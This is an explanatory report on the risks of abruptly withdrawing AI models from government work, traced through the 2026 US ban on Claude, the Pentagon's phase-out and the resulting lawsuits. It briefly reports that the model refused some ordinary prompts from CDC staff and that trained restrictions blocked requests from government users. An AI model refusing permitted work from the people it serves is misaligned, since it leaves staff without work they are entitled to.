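# Risks of abruptly removing AI systems from critical government workflows

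## How governments come to depend on outside AI models

The abrupt removal of an AI system from government means withdrawing it before a tested substitute is ready. This can happen because a government bans the supplier, the vendor refuses to continue service, another state imposes sanctions, or the company behind a model stops supporting it. In the best-known case, in February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The harm depends largely on how deeply the model is built into the agency's workflows. A workflow is the sequence of steps, people and software an agency uses to do a particular job, such as deciding a benefits claim or turning a day's satellite images into a briefing.

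### Weights, hosted models and deployed copies

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions become good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Language models belong to a wider class that the UK National Audit Office's *The NAOs AI Strategy* (2026) calls foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that users adapt to many tasks. Users often adapt a model by connecting it to trusted documents, so that its answers draw on those as well as on its training.

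A vendor can cut off an agency's access to a hosted model, because the model runs on the vendor's computers and the agency reaches it over a network. With a deployed copy, the model's weights run in an environment that the customer or its contractor controls. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, is deployed this way on Pentagon systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model once the customer has installed it, and cannot see what users type. (The Defense Department has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.) The evidence came from Anthropic. The government had earlier warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but it did not rebut this evidence.

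A deployed copy also doesn't improve or decay on its own, so a customer who wants something better has to install a newly trained model. Having the weights therefore protects an agency if the vendor cuts off access, but not if its own government orders it to stop using the model. It also doesn't keep the copy from falling behind newer models.

### From vendor to analyst

Several companies usually stand between an AI model's developer and the officials who use it. The developer trains the model, and a cloud company supplies computers that meet the government's security rules. An integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger government system, connects it to the agency's data and screens. Claude reached military analysts this way. Anthropic supplied the model, and cloud providers and the Defense Department tested it before approving it for use. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor,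 hosted it inside classified networks, as Scientific American reported in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Palantir also built it into the Maven Smart System, which shows commanders a digital map of the battlefield, helps them pick targets and pairs those targets with weapons, according to a March 2026 news report on ArcaMax. Analysts worked in Palantir's product and might never have dealt with Anthropic.

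The arrangement makes dependence hard to see from outside. Apart from a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found only one contract with Anthropic in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. Yet civilian agencies named Claude in 25 of the AI uses they reported for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That count is probably low, because the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to itemise every use of AI that comes with an off-the-shelf commercial product. Agencies may certify such uses as a group, so a model inside purchased software may not appear in the itemised list.

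Fixing problems also requires cooperation along the supply chain. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from agency staff. Anthropic, its partner companies and the government had to work together to restore normal use.

Slow approvals help explain why an agency ends up with a single supplier. A US government system needs a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before anyone may use it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the path from a first call for proposals to that approval "could be 18 months". Vetting Anthropic for clearance to support classified projects took 18 months by itself. The first vendor approved has no competitors for some time, and until early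 2026 Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic, later conceded to reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Such reliance can become lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave because switching costs too much.

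### Four levels of dependence

Governments depend least on chat tools that staff use by choice. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gave service members, civilian employees and contractors a government version of Google's Gemini. Someone who uses it to tidy a memo could still finish the memo within a day of losing access.

Using AI tends to become less voluntary over time, though. One official told Vincent that team members must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that its policy search application would move into the portal (*CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil*, 2026), so losing the portal would also mean losing the search tool. Staff cuts also increase dependence. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, told a conference in April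 that the department had "lost some really, really good people" through its resignation program and that GenAI.mil had meanwhile supplied a foundation of AI, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. If a chat tool is doing the work of people who have left, going back to the old way of working means hiring them again.

Maven is the clearest case of a model inside a larger product. Every US combatant command uses it, and Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. Any of those that the department has since switched off can no longer serve as a fallback. It is harder to say how much the military depends on the model and how much on the product around it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, behaved much like a chatbot and had no connection to weapons.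 If that is right, Maven without Claude would have lost its summaries but kept its map and data, and the military depended much more on Palantir than on Anthropic.

Dependence on AI models is more serious when their output feeds official decisions. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, has AI tools that identify grants and job descriptions in conflict with the president's orders on diversity programs, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Justice Department reports using machine-learning tools to triage threats at FBI field offices. Without those tools, staff would have to read every incoming threat themselves.

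Official labels are a poor guide to this kind of dependence. OMB's rules treat a use as "high-impact" only when the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, a test that Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called "extremely narrow". *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) found 32 uses, including the FBI triage tools, that agencies had placed in the riskier category in 2024 and removed from it in 2025. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the tool did not form the principal basis of a decision. Whatever its merits for protecting people's rights, the test is little help in judging whether work could continue without a tool, because removing a triage tool can stall the queue even if the tool decides nothing.

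An agent goes furthest, because it can open a file, look up a record, complete a form and pass it on without a person directing each step. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists among its high-impact uses an anomaly-detection product with "Automated Enforcement" in its name. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April. But in September another official complained to Vincent of being unable to build agents there, link the portal to other software or use it inside an email inbox. Many of the 100,000 may therefore be closer to saved instructions for a chatbot than to software that acts across an agency's systems. Where real agents do take over a process, their instructions may be the only current description of how the job runs, so an office that loses the agents can lose that description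 as well as the labour.

### How much AI governments use

US law requires most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 entries and excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive put the growth over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings and FedScoop put it at about 70%. The estimates differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive counted 1,757 uses, while Brookings's percentages imply a little over 2,100. Some of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting rather than any major change in use.

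Only 1,818 of the 3,611 entries in the federal inventory had reached the pilot stage or beyond, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings found better evidence of reliance on outside companies, with contractors involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies described the development. The Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies. An OMB official said that by 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 inventory entries, four times as many as Claude.

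The available figures for the military are headcounts. A senior official said that about 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users by April 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of August, in a workforce that Fortune (2026) put at 3 million. In late September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. The cumulative totals include anyone who has tried the portal once, so Harper's figure of about 500,000 people who use it nearly every day is a better measure of how many would miss GenAI.mil. Harper also reported more than 100,000 users for Maven.

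New Zealand is much smaller, but its use of AI is growing just as quickly. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's latest *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 59 public bodies reported 545 uses, up from 272 reported by 70 bodies a year earlier. Of the 545, 167 were in operation, about three times as many as before, and agents were already the third most common type of AI. Canada's first register covers more than 400 systems, including early research (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, Government of Canada, 2025). None of these counts measures how much work would stop if the systems were removed. The closest measure is a British staff survey, described in *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026), in which 27% of civil servants said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. If the estimates are right, that is a modest amount to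 lose, but a figure for the whole civil service would hide any office that had rebuilt its work around a model.

### Outage, replacement and the service gap

Abruptly removing an AI system leaves a service gap, which is the time between losing the system and having a tested substitute in use. In a short outage, the same system comes back, so staff wait or work by hand for an afternoon and the agency has nothing new to choose, test or approve. In a planned replacement, the agency tests the new system and puts it to work before retiring the old one. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. That may well be true, but the gap lasts until the agency knows that the new model can do the agency's own work.

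Whether a removal is abrupt depends on how much notice an agency gets compared with the time it needs to switch to a replacement. Six months' notice is too short if switching takes nine months, but a same-day withdrawal may do little harm to an agency that already runs a second, tested model.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 400 claims every working day and decides all of them with a model's help. The vendor gives 30 days' notice that it will withdraw the model, but the office needs 120 days to find, approve and test a replacement, which leaves it without a model for 90 days.

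| Working day | Event | Claims decided per day from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice arrives and the search for a replacement begins | 400 |
| 30 | The model goes and staff work by hand | 250 |
| 120 | The tested replacement goes into use | 450 |

The service gap lasts 90 days, and 150 claims go undecided each day, so the backlog reaches 13,500 by day 120. The replacement in this example is better than the old model and lets the office decide 50 more claims a day than it receives, but clearing the backlog still takes 270 working days, which is more than a year. If the office had 120 days' notice instead of 30, it would lose the same model, do the same work to replace it and pay the same bills for the move, but no backlog would form.

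The backlog also depends on how many people can still do the job by hand. If the office had cut its staff after adopting the model and could decide only 100 claims a day without it, the same 90 days would have left 27,000 claims waiting.

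## The removal of Claude from US agencies in 2026

US civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days of the president's order, some within hours. The military originally had six months to keep using the model while replacing it, and the Pentagon took about seven.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person deciding. Otherwise the terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. Most of the public record of the dispute over these terms comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling of 27 August in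 one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. According to the ruling, the dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right for itself and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. Claude might also collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, Anthropic's position was that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that mistakes could have grave consequences.

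The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibits the uses Anthropic was worried about, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a department statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording, so granting Anthropic's exceptions would have broken a rule meant for all suppliers.

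Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that the military call them in real time to get an exception. Amodei said that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Both accounts could be accurate. A ban on a category of use requires no phone calls while everyone agrees on what it covers, but someone has to decide borderline cases that come up during an operation, and the Pentagon did not want Anthropic to make those decisions.

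Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

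During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor. The Pentagon could therefore have changed suppliers without a ban, keeping Claude running until a replacement was ready.

### From a social media post to a written order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In the order, posted on Truth Social, he allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that used the products "at various levels", and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and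 said that it would continue serving the Pentagon for no more than six months. The same evening, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified military work.

Trump's post did not specify which agencies were "like" the Defense Department. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, might have had a good claim to the six months, but it sent Anthropic stop-work orders within days.

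The paperwork came after the announcements. Michael signed off a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received its letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March. Negotiations continued in the meantime. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

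The designation rested on two laws and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said the letter covered only Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Amodei also said the two sides had discussed a "smooth transition" in case they could not agree, and that Anthropic did not want to leave troops without important tools during major combat.

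Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then issued a memo implementing the ban. It gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The California district court dates the memo 5 March, but CBS News and Reuters, which both saw it, give 6 March. The appeals court in Washington also used 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The memo almost certainly bears the later date, and the California court may have mistakenly used the day the Pentagon announced the designation. Senior leaders received the memo on 9 March, the day Anthropic filed its lawsuits.

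### Civilian agencies switched off first

The court record describes what 13 civilian agencies did in the days after Trump's post. It separates agencies that ended their use of Claude from those that took only interim steps, a distinction that mattered to Anthropic's legal claims.

| Agency | Response | Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies | Ended use |
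| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access with immediate effect | Ended use |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Director announced the end of all use on X | Ended use |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and drop it as a subcontractor | Ended use |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model on 28 February, then prohibited all use | Ended use |
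| Treasury | Announced the end of all use on 2 March and had removed the models by the end of that week | Ended use |
| Energy | Nuclear security arm paused funded work that used Claude | Ended use |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all users | Ended use |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable its enterprise version | Interim |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March until further guidance | Interim |
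| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to take Claude off its website | Interim |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Interim |
| Commerce | Several offices removed the products in early March | Interim |

On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It had already committed to switching the model off, so staff had to take this inventory while losing the tool, rather than at the start of a planned replacement.

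The government's lawyers later played down the disruption, describing the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping" and a choice among "optional AI models". They were defending a lawsuit and had good reason to make the cut-offs look minor. Their description may still fit much of the civilian use, since an office that has Claude as one of several chatbots can switch to another. It does not fit the nuclear security agency, which paused the work that contractors were using Claude to do.

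The order also affected contractors. One company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations told the court that the ban had thrown workflows "into disarray" and left member companies without clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce. The associations were supporting Anthropic's case and did not say how many companies or projects were involved.

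Many of the civilian cut-offs did not last. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing the ban while the case went on. The order took effect on 2 April because the judge had delayed it for seven days to let the government appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). The following day GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement, put Anthropic back on its purchasing schedule and said it would offer Claude in its own chat tool. *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that by 6 April federal workers who had lost Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could log back in.

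GSA's users went without Claude for about five weeks. The original model then came back, so no replacement had to pass any tests. By then, the company that had moved its Food and Drug Administration work to another model had already paid to switch.

It is less clear which other agencies restored access. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists the 17 agencies covered by the injunction. They include the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts, none of which appears in the court's account of the cut-offs. The other 13 civilian agencies no longer had to obey the president's post, but each could still drop Claude for other lawful reasons. Treasury or State may have restored access without announcing it, or may not have restored it. In April, news organisations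 reported that NASA had started deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which suggests that at least one agency on the list had resumed business with the company.

### The military kept using Claude in wartime

The war with Iran began just after the ban, and the military kept using Claude. A person familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly searched large volumes of intelligence reports for patterns and summarised what it found. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing sources in the Washington Post, described Claude, used through Maven, as a key part of the campaign.

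The retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. That pace came from Maven as a whole, and Montgomery did not separate out Claude's contribution. Removing the tool that summarised intelligence would still have been a serious matter at that point. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, estimated that the department would need more than a month before it could begin moving off the products in use in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that work to install a different model was under way.

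Davies's memo let units ask to keep Claude beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). To qualify, the work had to be mission-critical, directly support national security operations and have "no viable alternative". The unit also had to submit a risk management plan, and only Davies could approve the request. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper to expect "a flurry of waiver requests".

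The exemption was potentially very wide when Davies wrote it. No other language model was running on the classified networks, so almost any mission-critical classified use of Claude might have met the "no viable alternative" test. As the Pentagon brought in OpenAI, Google and xAI, fewer uses could meet it, and the exemption became useful mainly in case the replacements arrived late.

The memo also told officials to remove Claude first from systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, which would have had the best case for an exemption. This sequence makes sense if Claude is the main danger, because the most sensitive systems need protecting soonest. If the greater danger is losing a working tool, an agency would want to practise on less important systems and leave the critical ones until last. The memo follows the first reasoning, although it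 also allows Claude's continued use in a war.

Contractors faced the same deadline. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify them, and the contractors had until day 180 to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. Some expected little disruption, including Lockheed Martin, which said it would look to other suppliers and anticipated "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model. For companies that did not know where their software used Claude, even compiling an inventory would be a substantial job.

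### The deadline moves

The end date changed twice in five weeks, according to *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) by Breaking Defense, which obtained a second memo from Davies and an Air Force notice to industry.

| Order | Date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post on X | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
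| Air Force Research Laboratory notice to contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

Davies's two memos are nearly identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The second memo restarted the 180 days from 2 April, the day Judge Lin's injunction took effect. The injunction stopped the Pentagon from enforcing one of its two designations, but left it free to change AI suppliers by lawful means. An order to remove Claude that did not mention supply chain risk would fit within those limits. This is the most likely reason for the second memo, although the only evidence is the date and the missing phrase.

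The injunction did not cover the removal's second legal basis. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under that other law, The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. Civilian staff were logging back in to Claude that week while the military continued removing it.

The restart gave the Pentagon 27 more days, but passing the order down took up much of the 180-day period. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove the products by 1 September. By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed.

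A contractor that first learned of the deadline from the letter had 54 days, less than a third of what the department had allowed. Some had heard earlier, since the laboratory told companies that had already responded to ignore the letter. The laboratory set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's to leave time for processing and contract changes. That was sensible for the laboratory, but the late notice and early deadline left less time for the people doing the replacement, and together they can turn a six-month phase-out into a two-month one.

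### The last months of use

The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete. He said all the work in Maven or with Palantir had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

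In March, Stanley estimated that the move would start no earlier than mid-April. If Michael's "months ago" means July at the latest, Maven changed models in about three months or less. That is quick for the military's most prominent use of Claude, and it supports a claim by a source close to Palantir that swapping the model inside its product is simple. It also suggests that the remaining 10% was slower to move. As the Pentagon's negotiator, however, Michael had a strong incentive to report a smooth exit. The 90% could also refer to systems, users or workloads, so it is unclear how much work remained.

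Some in the administration seemed less committed to the ban by then. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi described the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

By 5 October, after a delay, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 (2026), citing the BBC in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to Claude's presence in several systems. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put it at more than a month past Hegseth's deadline and described it as unexplained.

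Davies's second memo, which moved the deadline to 29 September, accounts for most of the month's delay. The Pentagon missed that date by at most six days and Hegseth's original date by up to 39 days, still well short of two months. Either delay is modest for a department that was still testing replacements in June. Few people outside the Pentagon knew about the extension when it was made in April, and Breaking Defense first reported the new date in July.

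The court rulings came too late to affect much of the removal. Judge Lin ruled the ban unlawful on 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out. On 25 September, four days before the final deadline, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has since asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

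Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on military systems. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and the Pentagon has now paid to replace Claude. Civilian agencies had not gone as far in replacing Claude when the injunction came, and GSA could turn it back on.

### What remains unpublished

There is no official count of the people who lost access to Claude. The closest figure is the 25 civilian uses that named Claude in the 2025 inventory, which excludes the military. The government also has not published what the removal cost. The dollar figures in the court record are Anthropic's forecasts of its own losses, which it estimated at several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if the full ban returned. They don't include the hours agencies spent finding, testing and approving replacements.

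The effect on military operations is just as unclear. Michael said that the move had "been great", that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Even if he described users' views fairly, their preferences are weak evidence of whether intelligence summaries became more or less accurate. Users would also probably have preferred newer models whichever company made them. A better test would be to have the old and new models summarise the same reports and check both for errors and omissions. The Pentagon has published no such test.

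Most of what is known about the case comes from lawsuits, in which neither side needed to measure lost work to win. Anthropic had to show harm to itself, and the government had little to gain from showing that its own order had disrupted its agencies. The Pentagon has also not disclosed how many exemptions Davies granted, which would directly measure how much work still had no substitute when the 180 days ran out.

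## Who can withdraw a system, and how

The US government ordered its own agencies to stop using Claude. An agency can also lose a model when the vendor stops supplying it, when another country's sanctions or export rules prohibit the vendor from doing so, or when officials switch it off after a security failure. These cases differ in who decides, under what authority, how much warning users get, and whether anyone can appeal. The office that depends on the system usually has little say in the decision.

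### Two US laws for excluding a supplier

A US agency can stop using a product without any special law, by ending the contract for its own convenience and choosing another supplier. Supply chain laws also let an agency keep a supplier out of its contractors' work on national security grounds, which courts are slow to question. The Pentagon relied on two of these laws in March 2026. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and heads of other agencies can use it too.

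| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Defense Secretary | Head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of an information technology product |
| What the agency can block | Supply of technology for national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
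| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court, in Anthropic's case | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 4713 provides for notice to the supplier, but neither law, as the courts describe it, provides for notice to the officials who use the product. The Pentagon's six months came from Trump and Hegseth, and Trump's order to the civilian agencies cited no statute.

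Neither law applies to a contractor's unrelated business. Section 3252 does not even cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally while doing military work. Hegseth's post on X therefore went well beyond both laws. In April the D.C. Circuit noted that contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers.

### Why the California court struck down one designation

On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and ruled against the president's order and Hegseth's post. Her main finding was that Anthropic's public criticism had set off the ban, and the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech. The company had kept the same two restrictions for two years, during which the government gave it a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its product. Officials did not mention supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the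 press. Michael's risk memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased.

The government said it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But it told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. The US District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have protected the company. The judge thought the government's other behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which applies to essential products, and officials were discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

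Judge Lin also faulted the Pentagon's procedure, holding that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a chance to respond before the government acted. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the memo behind the designation came from Michael, who ran research and engineering. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its records did not describe any milder measure it had considered. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

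Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against the decision. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Judge Lin allowed, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from unrelated business with the company.

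### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

The D.C. Circuit considered only section 4713, and its ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to target hostile states and other bad actors, so "manipulate" must involve intent to harm. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took the word to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it to deny a function, whatever its motives.

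The majority found enough evidence of risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit found that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about a military operation abroad, which Bot Mutiny identifies as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It reports that the dispute arose after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role. In the majority's view, this dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin, in the other court, pointed out that Anthropic had done nothing to stop Claude's use in the raid, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

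The majority held that any error in notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The judges also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and saw no causal link to the company's views on AI regulation.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252, whose narrower definition requires an adversary. The rulings conflict on why the Pentagon acted, and a higher court would have to settle that.

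Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", as a sign that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In her view, whichever company replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a tool for coercing suppliers.

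The majority's definition could cover any major AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The main remaining limit is the required finding that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the court did not scrutinize it closely. It accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" and did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude. While this ruling stands, an agency in a dispute with its AI vendor over contract terms can use section 4713 to exclude that vendor.

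Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses him from the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) objected that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, although the record of Congress's deliberations indicated that it had different threats in mind. Morse predicted that the full court will take the case, citing three major disputes since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings for the executive.

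Legal appeals are too slow to prevent a service gap. Anthropic sued five days after it received its letter, and the D.C. Circuit agreed to move quickly, but judgment still came 200 days later. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, because it did not want to force the military to keep an "unwanted vendor" during a war. In California the company won a temporary order in 17 days, which is fast for a lawsuit, but users at the General Services Administration still went without Claude for five weeks.

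### What a vendor can do to a model

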